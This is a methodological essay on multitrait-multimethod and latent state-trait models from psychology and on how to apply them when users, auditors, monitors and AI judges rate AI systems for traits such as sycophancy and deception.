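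They also advised researchers to choose methods that differ as much as possible, with different settings and observers in different roles. Agreement between such methods is impressive, but disagreement could come from the setting, the observer, or both.

In *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports* (2013), De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues object that researchers collect reports from several people because each sees something different, but then treat the differences as error. Their Operations Triad Model distinguishes three cases. In *converging operations*, the reports lead to the same conclusion. In *diverging operations*, they disagree because the behaviour really varies. In *compensating operations*, they disagree because of faults in the measurement, and the researcher may combine the reports statistically or discard the unreliable ones.

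To conclude that a disagreement reflects real variation, a researcher has to meet these conditions:

1. Predict the disagreement and its reason before collecting data, and set a threshold for what counts as agreement. In a treatment trial, for example, the threshold might be the same result on eight of ten outcome measures.
2. Show that each observer's reports are reliable and valid. One suggested standard is an internal consistency of at least 0.70 and a significant correlation with a third person's report of a related problem.
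3. Give every observer the same questions and the same answer scale.
4. Show that the disagreement follows differences in the behaviour itself, using a measure included for that purpose.

Predicting disagreement guards against inventing a context to explain it afterwards, and identical questions rule out differences in wording. However, a halo effect can satisfy every condition except the last, the measure of behaviour, so the decision depends on that measure. An observer with a fixed prejudice gives very consistent scores, and those scores may correlate with a third person's if the two share some of the prejudice.

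The model also has no category for a mixture, although the 0.40 could be half halo and half context. If a study finds no link between disagreement and behaviour, the researcher may treat the disagreement as error. But a poor measure of behaviour would also show no link, so the researcher should first check that the measure could have detected a difference.

### Children with a parent and with an examiner

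In *Linking Informant Discrepancies to Observed Variations in Young Children's Disruptive Behavior*, De Los Reyes, Henry and colleagues (2009) tested whether disagreements between parents and teachers correspond to variations in the children's behaviour. They observed 327 children aged three to five, each for about 50 minutes. Each child did similar frustrating tasks with the mother, with an examiner who was paying attention, and with the same examiner pretending to be busy. Coders who did not know the child's disruptive-behaviour status scored each part separately. A latent class analysis then sorted the children into four groups by the parts in which they had been disruptive.

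For 288 of the children, the researchers also had an interview with the mother and a questionnaire from the teacher. Mothers reported at least three symptoms of disruptive behaviour in 88 children and teachers in 60, but both reported them in only 24. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

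| Behaviour in the laboratory | Children | Mother reported a problem | Teacher reported a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disruptive | 134 | 22% | 14% |
| Disruptive with the mother only | 86 | 37% | 17% |
| Disruptive with the examiner only | 45 | 27% | 31% |
| Disruptive with both | 23 | 61% | 52% |

Mothers more often reported children who had been disruptive with their mothers, and teachers more often reported children who had been disruptive with the examiner. A difference in how harshly mothers and teachers judge would not alone produce this pattern.

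The children's behaviour in the laboratory matched the adults' reports, but only loosely. Among the children who were disruptive with only one adult, 51 had a problem reported by the mother or the teacher but not both. The odds that the report came from the mother were 3.7 times higher for children who had been disruptive with her than for those who had been disruptive with the examiner (95% interval about 1.1 to 13). The mother, the teacher or both also reported a problem in 43 of the 134 children who were not disruptive in the laboratory. Those reports may be wrong, or 50 minutes may have been too short for the behaviour to appear.

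De Los Reyes and colleagues also considered whether the severity of a child's problems or harsh parenting could explain the match. Severity did not differ significantly between the groups, but only 106 children counted as impaired, so the test could have missed a difference. Controlling for parenting barely changed which group a child fell into, but this doesn't test whether parenting explains the mothers' reports. Even if harsh parenting caused the misbehaviour, the children would still have behaved differently with their mothers, and the mothers' reports would be accurate. A more serious weakness is that mothers were interviewed while teachers filled in a questionnaire. Both covered the same symptoms, but the study does not fully meet the Operations Triad Model's later requirement that the questions be identical.

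### Job candidates in assessment centres

In an assessment centre, job candidates complete several exercises, such as a group discussion and an *in-basket* (a pile of documents to deal with). After every exercise, assessors rate each candidate on several dimensions, such as planning and leadership. As in the invented table, ratings of different dimensions in one exercise correlate highly, while ratings of one dimension in different exercises correlate weakly. *Task-Based Assessment Centres and Work Outcomes* describes the traditional view that the dimensions are what matters and the exercises are sources of error.

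Lance, Smith and colleagues (2000), in *Assessment Center Exercise Factors Represent Cross-Situational Specificity, Not Method Bias*, compared this view with the alternative that candidates really perform differently in different exercises. In three samples, the part of the ratings specific to an exercise correlated with outside measures related to performance, which there would be little reason to expect if that part were only bias. The finding shows that exercise effects contain something real, but it doesn't rule out some halo. The outside measures included tests of cognitive ability, which don't measure behaviour in a particular exercise, so they provide a weaker test than the observations of children with each adult.

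*Trying to Understand the Different Pieces of the Construct Validity Puzzle* (Lievens, 2002) reports an experiment that varied both the observers and the behaviour. Twenty-six occupational psychologists, 20 managers and 27 students watched videos of four candidates, who performed either consistently or inconsistently across exercises, and either similarly or differently across dimensions. The ratings both agreed across exercises and clearly distinguished between dimensions for only one candidate, and only when the raters were psychologists or managers. One would expect this if good ratings require both a competent observer and a candidate who is consistent and has distinct strengths. Lievens concludes that poor design and unreliable assessors contribute to the usual pattern, but that inconsistent performance is especially important.

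Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues (2011), in *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers*, argue against some researchers' proposal to abandon dimensions altogether. They grouped narrow dimensions into broader ones, because a high correlation between leadership and persuasiveness may just mean that the two overlap. In four samples, the best description of the ratings included broad dimensions, exercises and general performance. Adding the broad dimensions to the exercises and general performance also improved predictions of managers' effectiveness and success.

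Hoffman and colleagues add that earlier support for the model without separate dimensions may be a statistical artefact. A 2007 simulation often favoured that model even when the simulated data contained dimensions, because the fuller model failed to produce a usable solution. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* lists convergence problems and ambiguous distinctions between traits and methods among the limits of factor models for such tables. The evidence from outside the ratings is therefore more persuasive than the fit of either model, and it supports both exercises and dimensions.

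Sycophancy and deceptiveness can overlap in an AI system, much as leadership and persuasiveness do. A system that praises a bad business plan may be showing both. This overlap should raise the correlation between scores for the two traits, whether the scores come from the same observer or from different ones. Adding a trait with no obvious link to either, such as wordiness, would show whether an observer's scores rise together even when the traits have little in common.

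### Checking reports against behaviour in each setting

The child study suggests a test that would also have strengthened the assessment-centre research. The evaluator measures behaviour independently in each setting, then checks whether each observer's reports agree more with the measure from the setting that observer saw than with the measure from another setting.

In the invented table, a perfect measure of sycophancy would give the following correlations with the users' scores, assuming that everything the three observers share is real behaviour:

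| Source of the 0.40 | Measured in the deployed products | Measured in the sandbox | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo only | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Half halo, half context | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| Context only | 0.87 | 0.40 | 2.14 |

A noisy measure would lower both correlations but leave their ratio unchanged, provided it was equally noisy in both settings. The ratio therefore gives an estimate of the part due to context:

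var(SC) = 0.35 × (ratio − 1)

If the measure is more accurate in one setting, every observer's scores will correlate better with it there, so the evaluator should also check that the auditor's scores correlate better with behaviour in the sandbox than with behaviour in the products. If part of the 0.35 is a bias that all the observers share, the formula overstates the role of context.

The measure should not depend on an observer's overall impression. For sycophancy, an evaluator could ask factual questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion in the prompt and count how often the answer changes to match it. For deception, the evaluator could check a system's statements about its tool use against the logs. Each trait needs its own measure because a user who sees a system flatter people may assume that it also lies. That user's deception scores will then follow measured sycophancy in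 the product more closely than measured deception.

An AI judge is a risky measure if it shares a blind spot with one of the observers, because the shared error will make that observer look accurate. Measuring the wrong setting is also risky, since a laboratory copy of a product may lack the fault that users reported. Records from the real product, such as Anthropic's routing records, avoid this second problem.

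### A proposed matrix for language models

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for evaluating language models. It represents each answer as a point in a space, such as a map of political positions, and groups nine existing metrics under three traits: instability, position and breadth of expression. Its methods are changes to the prompt or the conversation, such as rewording a question, giving the model a persona, extending the conversation, switching language and asking for step-by-step reasoning. Observers appear only in a separate row for the stability of AI judges.

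Some of these prompt changes also change the context. A paraphrase shouldn't change the answer's meaning, so it is reasonable to call a shift after rewording unwanted. But a model that gives different political answers in Arabic and English may treat two groups of users differently, and the evaluator probably wants to know that. The framework's equation labels the shift due to a prompt change "systematic bias", following the older reading of method effects. If the model shifts under every kind of change, the framework counts this instability as a trait.

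Campbell and Fiske's comparisons also require measuring every trait by every method, but Sakhawat and colleagues assign each prompt change to a single trait. For example, they use rewording only to measure instability, and prompts that ask for both sides of an issue only to measure breadth. The table therefore lacks the correlations between different traits measured by the same method that would reveal a method effect. The framework also excludes code, arithmetic and formal logic, where changing one character can reverse the meaning.

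Observer bias can still enter through the software that turns answers into points. If it places an Arabic sentence far from an English sentence with the same meaning, the model will seem to change its position when only the measurement has changed. To detect this, an evaluator could have bilingual raters place a sample of the same answers on the map without the software. To build a full matrix, the evaluator would score several traits in every language, with at least two kinds of observer for each.

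## Choosing a latent model to suit the kinds of observer

A statistical model can divide observers' ratings into a trait, each observer's contribution and random error. It uses *latent variables*, quantities that nobody observes directly, which the model infers from the pattern of scores. If the evaluator has only ratings of a system's answers, the system's tendency to flatter people is a latent variable. A *factor loading* is the average change in a score when the latent variable rises by one unit. If flattery has a loading of 0.8 on one rubric question and 0.2 on another, the same rise in flattery changes the first score four times as much, on average.

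Different models can fit the same ratings but divide them into different components. In *Structural equation modeling of multitrait-multimethod data*, Eid, Nussbeck and colleagues (2008) criticise researchers' habit of searching for whichever model fits well, and argue that the kind of observer should determine the choice.

### Which observers are interchangeable

*Interchangeable observers* come from one pool and have the same role. Koch, Schultze and colleagues (2014), in *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods*, add that these observers have roughly the same access to the target's behaviour, as when several students rate one teacher. *Structurally different observers* have different roles, such as a child, a parent and a class teacher. Once a researcher has chosen the child, the parent is fixed, and nobody drawn from a pool could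 take the parent's place. "Interchangeable" describes how the researcher selects observers. It does not mean that their ratings are identical, as Koch, Schultze and colleagues point out in *A Multilevel CFA-MTMM Model for Nested Structurally Different Methods*.

Human raters are interchangeable if an evaluator draws them from one pool to read the same transcripts. A user, a laboratory auditor and an automated monitor are structurally different, because the user knows what they wanted from the conversation, the auditor sees tests, and the monitor scans logs. Randomly chosen users of one product can also count as interchangeable, even though each has seen only their own conversations.

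AI judges are harder to classify. Several judges that read the same transcripts with the same rubric have the same role and access, but evaluators seldom draw them at random. They usually pick a few well-known models, each with its own lasting tendencies, as Sunkavalli's essay scores showed. It is generally safer to treat each judge as a fixed observer and limit the conclusions to the judges used.

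An evaluator who wants to generalise to AI judges as a class could list every eligible combination of model and prompt and draw from the list at random, but this would take many judges. With only five, the 95% interval for the variance of their severity would run from about a third to eight times the estimate, even if severity followed a normal distribution. Repeated runs of one judge are interchangeable, but they all share that judge's consistent errors.

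Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014) describe a partial check in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*. If observers are interchangeable, each question should have the same loading and the same *intercept* (the expected score when the latent variable is zero) for all of them. Suppose a researcher asks someone to bring two randomly selected friends, but the person brings a best friend and a distant acquaintance. The two know different things about the person, so a model with equal loadings and intercepts may fit badly.

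Observers in different roles can also pass this check without being interchangeable, because they may happen to use a scale in the same way. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, note that random selection from one pool is the sufficient condition for interchangeability, and that the ratings can't be used to test whether it holds.

### The multilevel model for interchangeable observers

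For interchangeable observers, Eid and colleagues recommend a *multilevel model*, in which ratings are grouped by target. When a rater scores a system on one question, the model divides the score into

Y = T + λU + e

T is the trait, defined here as the expected rating of that system over all raters in the pool. U is the individual rater's deviation from T, λ is the question's loading on that deviation, and e is random error.

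With only one question, we couldn't separate a rater's deviation (U) from random error (e), because both vary from one rating to the next. Meiser and Steinwascher (2014), in *Different kinds of interchangeable methods in multitrait-multimethod analysis*, explain that the model separates them by using several questions and assuming that a rater's deviation affects all of them. For example, a rater who dislikes a system will mark it down throughout the rubric, while random errors differ from question to question.

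If T makes up 60% of the error-free variance in one rater's scores and U makes up 40%, the average of five raters' scores has an error-free variance of 0.60 + 0.40/5 = 0.68, of which T is 88%. More raters would raise this share further. But T is only the consensus of the pool, so it includes any error that all the raters share, and AI judges often share errors.

### The reference model for structurally different observers

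An average over a user, an auditor and a monitor has no such pool behind it. For observers like these, Eid and colleagues recommend the *CT-C(M−1) model*, short for "correlated traits, correlated methods minus one". The evaluator chooses one of the M observers as the reference and measures the others against it. If the auditor is the reference, the scores on one question are

auditor: Y = T + e

user: Y = α + λT + γM + e

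T is now the auditor's error-free score. α + λT is the best straight-line prediction of the user's error-free score from the auditor's, and M, the *method factor*, is the user's error-free score minus that prediction. The monitor has a similar equation with its own method factor. The auditor has no method factor, which is why the model's name includes "minus one". A method factor has a mean of zero and is uncorrelated with T because it is the residual from a regression on T.

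Suppose the user's error-free scores correlate at 0.5 with the auditor's across many systems. The auditor's scores then predict 0.5² = 25% of the error-free variance in the user's scores. This share is called the *consistency*, and the other 75% is the *method specificity*. If the user's reports have a reliability of 0.8, then 20% of their observed variance is shared with the auditor, 60% is specific to the user and 20% is random error.

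The 25% may seem to conflict with the previous section, where a correlation of 0.35 between observers meant that they had 35% of their variance in common. The two figures answer different questions. Suppose the user's and the auditor's error-free scores each have a variance of 1, half of it from the system's disposition, S. The other half of the user's score, u, comes from the context and slant specific to the user, and the other half of the auditor's, a, comes from those specific to the auditor. The correlation is then 0.5, and the method factor, scaled to the user's scores, is

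(S + u) − 0.5(S + a) = 0.5S + u − 0.5a

The variance of the "user-specific" part is 0.125 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.75. Only two thirds of that variance comes from the user's side. One sixth comes from the system's disposition, which the auditor's scores capture imperfectly, and one sixth comes from the auditor's context and slant.

The user's half is u = SC + SO, where SC is the system's special reaction to the product and SO is the user's slant towards the system. The model estimates only their combined effect, so 75% specificity does not mean 75% bias. Separating the two requires a crossed grid, in which the auditor also rates the deployed product. If u is entirely slant, the auditor's scores for the product will still correlate at 0.5 with the user's. If u is entirely context and the auditor has no slant, the correlation will rise to 1.

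### How the choice of reference changes the result

Suppose the monitor's error-free scores correlate at 0.7 with the user's and 0.4 with the auditor's. The user's reports are the same in both rows below.

| Reference | User's variance shared with the reference | User's specific variance |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 25% | 75% |
| Monitor | 49% | 51% |

With the auditor as reference, the user's and the monitor's method factors correlate at

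(0.7 − 0.5 × 0.4) / √(0.75 × 0.84) = 0.63

so these two observers share a view that the auditor does not. They may both have seen the deployed product, or they may have the same bias. With the monitor as reference, this shared view becomes part of the trait.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire* reports a similar pattern in ratings of children, with teachers as the reference. Mothers' and fathers' method factors for the same trait correlated at 0.71 to 0.82, so when mothers rated a child higher than the teacher's score predicted, fathers tended to do so too. Each parent's method factors for different traits mostly correlated below 0.20, which is evidence against a strong halo effect. But both parents see the child at home, so their agreement doesn't show whether they share a bias or have seen the same behaviour.

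Koch and colleagues advise choosing the most distinctive, valid and reliable observer as the reference. Geiser, Burns and Servera mention a study of gifted children that compared ratings by children, parents and teachers with ability tests. For AI systems, a count of false statements about tool use, checked against the logs, could likewise serve as the reference. The count and the ratings can be on different scales because consistency and specificity are proportions.

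Method factors have a mean of zero by definition, so they can't show whether users are harsher than auditors overall. Geiser and colleagues describe two models that can. The *latent difference model* subtracts the reference observer's error-free score from another observer's, and the average difference is the gap between them. The *latent means model* compares each observer with the average of all observers. Both models require the questions to have equal loadings and intercepts across observers. Otherwise, a difference may only mean that a 4 from one observer is not equivalent to a 4 from another. If only some observers meet this condition, the difference model can still be used for them, but the means model generally needs all observers to meet it. If the users saw the product and the auditors saw a sandbox, even an accurate gap combines the effects of context and severity.

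### A panel inside each role

With one user per system, the evaluator can't tell whether a deviation from the auditor's rating is specific to that user or shared by users in general. *A CTC(M−1) Model for Different Types of Raters* solves this by having several interchangeable users rate each system, with the auditor as the reference. The model divides the users' deviation from the reference into a *common* part that users share and a *unique* part that is specific to one user.

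Suppose, as before, that one user's error-free scores correlate at 0.5 with the auditor's, and that the error-free scores of two randomly chosen users of the same system correlate at 0.6 with each other.

| Part of one user's error-free score | Share | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the auditor | 25% | 0.5² |
| Common to users but not predictable from the auditor | 35% | 0.60 − 0.25 |
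| Unique to one user | 40% | 1 − 0.60 |

Averaging many users' ratings removes the 40% of variance that is unique to each user. The auditor's scores then predict 0.25 / 0.60 = 42% of the variance in the users' average, up from 25% for one user, although no individual's ratings have changed. An evaluator comparing agreement across studies should therefore check how many raters each score combines.

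If the users rated their own conversations, the part unique to each user may reflect what happened in those conversations. If they all rated the same transcripts, it can only come from how each user judged them. The common 35% still mixes the product's effect on the system with any bias the users share, and only a crossed grid can separate the two. Using a panel of auditors instead of one would keep a single auditor's quirks out of the reference.

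### Raters who score many systems

The multilevel model assumes that each rater scores only one target. Meiser and Steinwascher object that raters often score several, as when the same students rate more than one of their teachers. If a student is harsh with all of them, those ratings depend on each other, which violates the model's assumptions. AI judges raise the same problem because they usually score every system in a study.

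Koch, Schultze and colleagues, in *A Cross-Classified CFA-MTMM Model for Structurally Different and Nonindependent Interchangeable Methods*, use the overlap to divide the unique part further:

unique part = R + I

R is the rater's general severity or leniency, and I is the *interaction*, the deviation that remains for this particular rater and target after accounting for R. In their example, a teacher usually rates students two points too high, and one student's average rating from all teachers is 3. We would expect the teacher to give this student a 5, but the teacher dislikes the student and gives a 1, so R is +2 and I is −4. If the teacher had rated only this student, the researcher would have seen a deviation of −2 and could not have separated it into R and I.

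The researchers applied the model to a German school study in which students rated their own interest in school and their academic self-concept. Several teachers rated each student, and some teachers rated as many as 66 students. The self-reports were the reference. The shares below are fractions of the error-free variance in a single teacher's ratings.

| Part of the rating | Academic interest | Academic self-concept |
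|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the student's self-report | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| Common to teachers but not predictable from the self-report | 24–33% | 23–27% |
| The teacher's general severity | 23–28% | 13–14% |
| The particular teacher and student | 41–52% | 57–60% |

The largest part is specific to particular pairs of teacher and student. Koch and colleagues call such deviations biases, but add that the word does not imply a false judgement. The teachers taught different subjects, and a student may really be keen in music and bored in mathematics. The teacher-student interaction therefore includes context-dependence as well as personal likes and dislikes. If several AI judges score the same transcripts, differences in context cannot explain the interaction, which then shows how the judges differ in their treatment of particular systems.

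The self-reports also predicted more of the variance that teachers shared (6–10%) than they did for one teacher (2–3%), as in the user panel example. The shared deviations for the two traits correlated at 0.84, so students whom teachers as a group rated unexpectedly high on interest also tended to be rated unexpectedly high on self-concept. This could indicate a halo effect, unlike the parents' ratings.

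The model assumes that raters are selected independently of targets. Koch and colleagues doubt that this was true of the students and teachers, and suggest assigning targets to raters at random. That is easy when raters judge stored transcripts, but harder when they are users reporting on products they chose themselves. The suggested minimum of 100 targets and 100 raters, with about five ratings for each, is more demanding.

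Koch and colleagues cite a simulation in which the simpler multilevel model, which ignores the overlap, still estimated consistency and specificity well. The main problem was with some of the standard errors, especially with fewer than ten raters per target. An evaluator who wants only the size of the unique part can therefore use the simpler model, but one who wants to recalibrate a harsh judge needs R. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* shows how to fit models of this type with PLmixed, a package for the statistical language R.

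### The trifactor model

The *trifactor model* is for a single trait that several observers rate on the same list of questions. It needs no reference observer. Each score is the sum of an intercept, three weighted latent variables and random error:

Y = ν + aC + bP + cQ + e

C is the *common factor*, the view of the system that all the observers share. P is the *perspective factor* of the observer who gave the score. Q is specific to the question, whoever answers it. Without Q, if a user and an auditor both noticed that a system invents citations, their agreement on that one question would make them appear to agree about its honesty in general more than they do.

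The loadings a, b and c show what each question measures. Answers to a question with a high b and a low a depend mainly on who is answering, so the question is a poor measure of the system. When one observer answers the whole list, such a question can look like a good measure because its answers correlate with that observer's other answers.

The evaluator can also add predictors of C and P. For example, users whose program has just crashed might rate a system as less honest. If only these users rate it lower, the crash affects their P. If all the observers do, the crash predicts C, perhaps because less honest systems also cause more crashes.

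Scores on C can serve as a single measure of each system, with the observers' individual views removed. But they also leave out real behaviour that only one observer could see. If a system tells lies only in the deployed product, which only users see, much of its lying will count as the users' perspective.

### A context-specific model

A latent model can also build on Kraemer's mix-and-match rule for reports on children by parents, teachers and the children themselves. The researcher states before the analysis which contexts each observer's reports reflect, instead of naming the components afterward.

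Suppose users see the deployed product, an auditor sees a sandbox, and a monitor covers both. Let H be the system's special reaction to the product and K its reaction to the sandbox. Apart from each observer's own remainder, the error-free scores are

users: T + H

auditor: T + K

monitor: T + H + K

If T, H, K and the remainders are uncorrelated, the users and the auditor agree only because of T, while the users and the monitor also agree because of H. Suppose every score has a variance of 1, and the users and the auditor correlate at 0.3 with each other and at 0.6 each with the monitor. Then T has a variance of 0.3, and H and K each have a variance of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

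The result depends on how the monitor combines the two settings. If its score reflects their average instead of their sum, it contains only half of H and half of K, and the variances of H and K double to 0.6. The evaluator can avoid assuming either one by scoring the monitor separately in each setting. The extra agreement between users and monitor might also come from a shared bias, for instance if the developer trained the monitor on users' complaints.

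A model with one common factor cannot explain these three correlations. It would attribute 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.2, or 120%, of the monitor's variance to that factor, leaving −20% for everything else. Variance cannot be negative, and the negative estimate here means that the model omits the settings that the monitor shares with the other observers. In a small sample, a negative estimate can also result from chance.

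### When the estimation fails

Besides negative variances, two other failures are common. The software may not *converge*, meaning it never settles on a set of estimates. In the study of mothers, fathers and teachers, the model didn't converge until the researchers dropped three questions. A factor may also *collapse*, which Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart define as having no loading that differs significantly from zero.

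A collapsed factor changes the meaning of the trait. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart describe a 2006 quality-of-life study by Chen and colleagues, in which the factor specific to mental health had a negative variance estimate and four of its five loadings were non-significant. After the researchers dropped that factor, the supposedly general factor became specific to mental health. Similarly, if the users' method factor collapses in a study of AI systems, the "trait" becomes whatever users report. An evaluator who didn't notice could mistake the users' view for the system's disposition. The CT-C(M−1) model also ties the trait to one observer, but the evaluator chooses that observer in advance.

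To find out how often such failures occur, Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart simulated one trait, three observers and three questions per observer, with samples of 250 or 1,000 targets. They generated some data from a model for interchangeable observers and some from CT-C(M−1), then fitted four models to each dataset, for a total of 864,000 fits. The models that matched the data converged more than 99% of the time and produced impossible variances or correlations in fewer than 0.5% of fits. The *correlated-methods model*, which includes a method factor for every observer and allows these factors to correlate, converged only about 65% of the time. Between 7% and 23% of its fits produced impossible estimates, depending on the data and the type of error.

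Factors collapsed more often when a model with unequal loadings and a method factor for every observer was fitted to data from structurally different observers. The problem was worst when two observers shared much of their deviation from the reference, as the mothers and fathers did.

The usual measures of fit rarely showed when a model was wrong. The correlated-methods model passed all of them on data generated by a different model. With 250 targets, one common measure rejected the correct model for interchangeable observers 43% of the time. Good fit is therefore a weak reason to prefer a model, and the evaluator should choose one before looking at the scores, based on the observers' roles and how they were selected.

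### The dispute over correlated methods

Some researchers still favour the correlated-methods model. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart acknowledge a 2013 argument by Castro-Schilo and colleagues that it may be the most plausible account of how such data generally arise. Observers often share biases, as Kohli's panel of AI judges did, and a model that doesn't let method factors correlate would treat the shared error as part of the trait.

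The simulation cannot show which model is more realistic, because Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart generated all their data from the two models they recommend. The 65% convergence rate therefore comes only from data that did not match the correlated-methods model. They note, however, that earlier studies found estimation problems even when the model was correct.

There is a simple reason for such problems. As *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* sets out, the correlated-methods model expresses each score as an intercept, a trait part, a method part and an error, with traits and methods uncorrelated. Suppose three observers' error-free scores all correlate at 0.5. If the trait accounts for a share v of each observer's variance, the method factors must correlate at

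(0.5 − v) / (1 − v)

| Share due to the trait | Required correlation between method factors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.29 |
| 0% | 0.50 |

All three rows reproduce the same correlations between observers. The model can distinguish them only if some questions depend more on the trait and others more on the observer's method factor. When the questions are alike in this respect, the data provide almost no basis for choosing among the rows.

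The model may therefore describe AI judges correctly and still be impossible to estimate from their ratings. Adding more judges that share the same errors would not help, because they could agree either because they are right or because they make the same mistake. With a set of correctly labeled transcripts, the evaluator could measure how strongly the judges' errors correlate and set the correlation in the model to that value instead of estimating it from the ratings.

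## Separating lasting disposition from the occasion

If an auditor and a panel of users all rate an AI system on the same afternoon, their agreement may reflect the system's disposition or something that happened to it that afternoon. *Latent state-trait theory*, from psychology, separates the two using measurements of the same targets on several occasions. Steyer, Mayer and colleagues (2015) revised the theory, starting from four facts: observations are fallible, they always occur in a situation, they always depend on a method, and every person has a past.

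### Trait, state and error

The theory divides a score into

Y = T + Z + e

A target's *latent state*, T + Z, is the average score it would get if it were scored repeatedly in exactly the same situation, and e is the random error in any one score. T is the *trait*, the target's average over all the situations it might be in. Z, the *state residual*, is how far the situation moves the target from that average. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* notes that the average within one situation is hypothetical for a person. An evaluator can often estimate it for an AI system by sending the same prompt many times.

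Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, define three coefficients:

consistency = var(T) / var(Y)

occasion specificity = var(Z) / var(Y)

reliability = consistency + occasion specificity

Suppose an evaluator scores many AI systems for sycophancy on two days. Each day's test has two *parallel* halves, which use different prompts but measure sycophancy equally well. Across systems, halves from the same day correlate at 0.75, and halves from different days correlate at 0.40. (These correlations and those in the variants below are invented.) Halves from different days share only the trait, while halves from the same day also share the state residual.

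| Part of a half-test score | Share of variance | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Trait (consistency) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| State residual (occasion specificity) | 0.35 | 0.75 − 0.40 |
| Random error | 0.25 | 1 − 0.75 |

The evaluator should compare results from the first half of the prompts on one day with results from the second half on the other day. Comparing the same half across both days would also count any lasting reaction to those particular prompts as part of the trait.

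*Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* used this kind of calculation because its sample was too small for a full latent model. For a task in which children had to hold back a response, it split 14 trials into two halves and calculated the coefficients from the covariances within and between two occasions. It cites evidence that the method is nearly unbiased with as few as ten people. The estimates can still be very imprecise, since a correlation of 0.40 among ten targets has a 95% interval from about −0.31 to 0.82.

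More prompts on the same day reduce the error but not the state residual, so the trait's share of the variance in the average score cannot exceed 0.40 / 0.75, or 53%. Ten half-tests on ten different days would reduce both and raise the trait's share to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60/10), or 87%.

An evaluator tracking a system's changes from day to day needs a different figure, the reliability of the system's deviations from its own average. Here it is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25), or 58%. Nacke and Mayer point out that this reliability can be high even when occasion specificity is low. For example, a very precise intelligence test could measure small daily changes well.

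### When one judge scores both halves

Now suppose one judge scored both halves each day. On Monday a system's first answer impresses the judge, who marks the rest of its answers generously. By Thursday the impression has worn off. The judge's passing impression raises the correlation between the two halves on the same day, but not between days, just as a real change in the system's behaviour on Monday would. The model therefore counts it as occasion specificity.

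A judge's mood affects the correlations only if the judge scores some systems in a good mood and others in a bad one. If a judge is biased towards a system on both days, that bias raises both correlations, so the model includes it in the trait.

An AI judge's temporary bias, the nearest thing it has to a mood, usually lasts for one call. If the judge scores both halves in the same call, a random early verdict can affect all the later ones. Scoring each half in a new call prevents this, but the judge may still overreact consistently to something unusual in that day's transcripts.

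A second, interchangeable judge who reads the same transcripts makes it possible to separate these effects. Suppose the two halves now correlate as follows:

| | Same day | Different days |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Different judges | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If the parts are independent and add up, the shares are:

| Part of the score | Share of variance | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting, shared by the judges | 0.30 | 0.30 |
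| Lasting, specific to one judge | 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.30 |
| Specific to the day, shared by the judges | 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 |
| Specific to the day and to one judge | 0.15 | 0.75 − 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.30 |
| Random error | 0.25 | 1 − 0.75 |

With one judge, occasion specificity appeared to be 0.35, but the two judges shared only 0.20 of that. Similarly, 0.10 of the apparent consistency of 0.40 was one judge's lasting slant. Errors that both judges make would still be counted as the system's behaviour.

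### Adding observers with different roles

The LST-COM model, which Koch, Schultze and colleagues (2016), in *A Multimethod Latent State-Trait Model for Structurally Different And Interchangeable Methods*, proposed, extends this approach to panels of interchangeable observers combined with observers in other roles. As in the CT-C(M−1) model, the evaluator chooses one observer or method as the reference. The model then divides each rating from a panel member into six parts and random error. If the reference is an automatic check for flattery and the panel consists of users, the parts might look like this:

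| | Lasting | On one occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the reference | A system scores high on flattery with both the check and users | Both record more flattery than usual on Monday |
| Common to users only | Users always find the system more flattering than the check predicts | Users find it more flattering than the check predicts on Monday |
| Unique to one user | One user always marks it down more than other users do | That user is annoyed with it on Monday |

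The annoyed user's Monday ratings no longer count as evidence that the system changed, because other users who saw the same behaviour did not react the same way. The formal definitions in *Supplemental Text to the Manuscript “A Multimethod Latent State-Trait Model”* allow this by treating the target's situation and the rater's situation as separate. The two can vary independently, since a system may be running on a faulty server whether or not its rater has a headache.

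With only one auditor and no panel for comparison, the model cannot distinguish the auditor's mood from something that only the auditor noticed that day. The model also does not include a separate rater's situation for the reference. In the supplement's example, the reference is a person's self-report, so the target and rater are the same. If an evaluator used an auditor as the reference, the auditor's moods would become part of the system's state, so an automatic check is a safer choice.

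The model also assumes that the effects of one occasion are unrelated to those of the next. If a user stays annoyed for a month and all the ratings are collected in that month, the annoyance will look like a lasting slant.

An evaluator who doesn't need to separate lasting disposition from the occasion can use the simpler LS-COM model from 2014. It estimates a state for each occasion, so the evaluator can check whether agreement between roles changes over time. In simulations, Koch and colleagues recovered its parameters well with only five observations per parameter.

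### What an occasion is for an AI system

*Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models* shows that models of occasions have the same mathematical structure as models of interchangeable raters, with situations in place of raters. Just as interchangeable raters come from one pool, random situations should differ only by chance. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, warn that unrecorded situations are not necessarily random. If these situations differ systematically, the state residual mixes the effects of time and situation.

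For an AI system, at least five different things might count as a new occasion. Applying the theory's definitions to them gives:

| What is new | Does it fit the random-situation assumption? | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the answer | No, because the situation is unchanged | Random error |
| A conversation | Yes, if drawn at random from one pool | Occasion |
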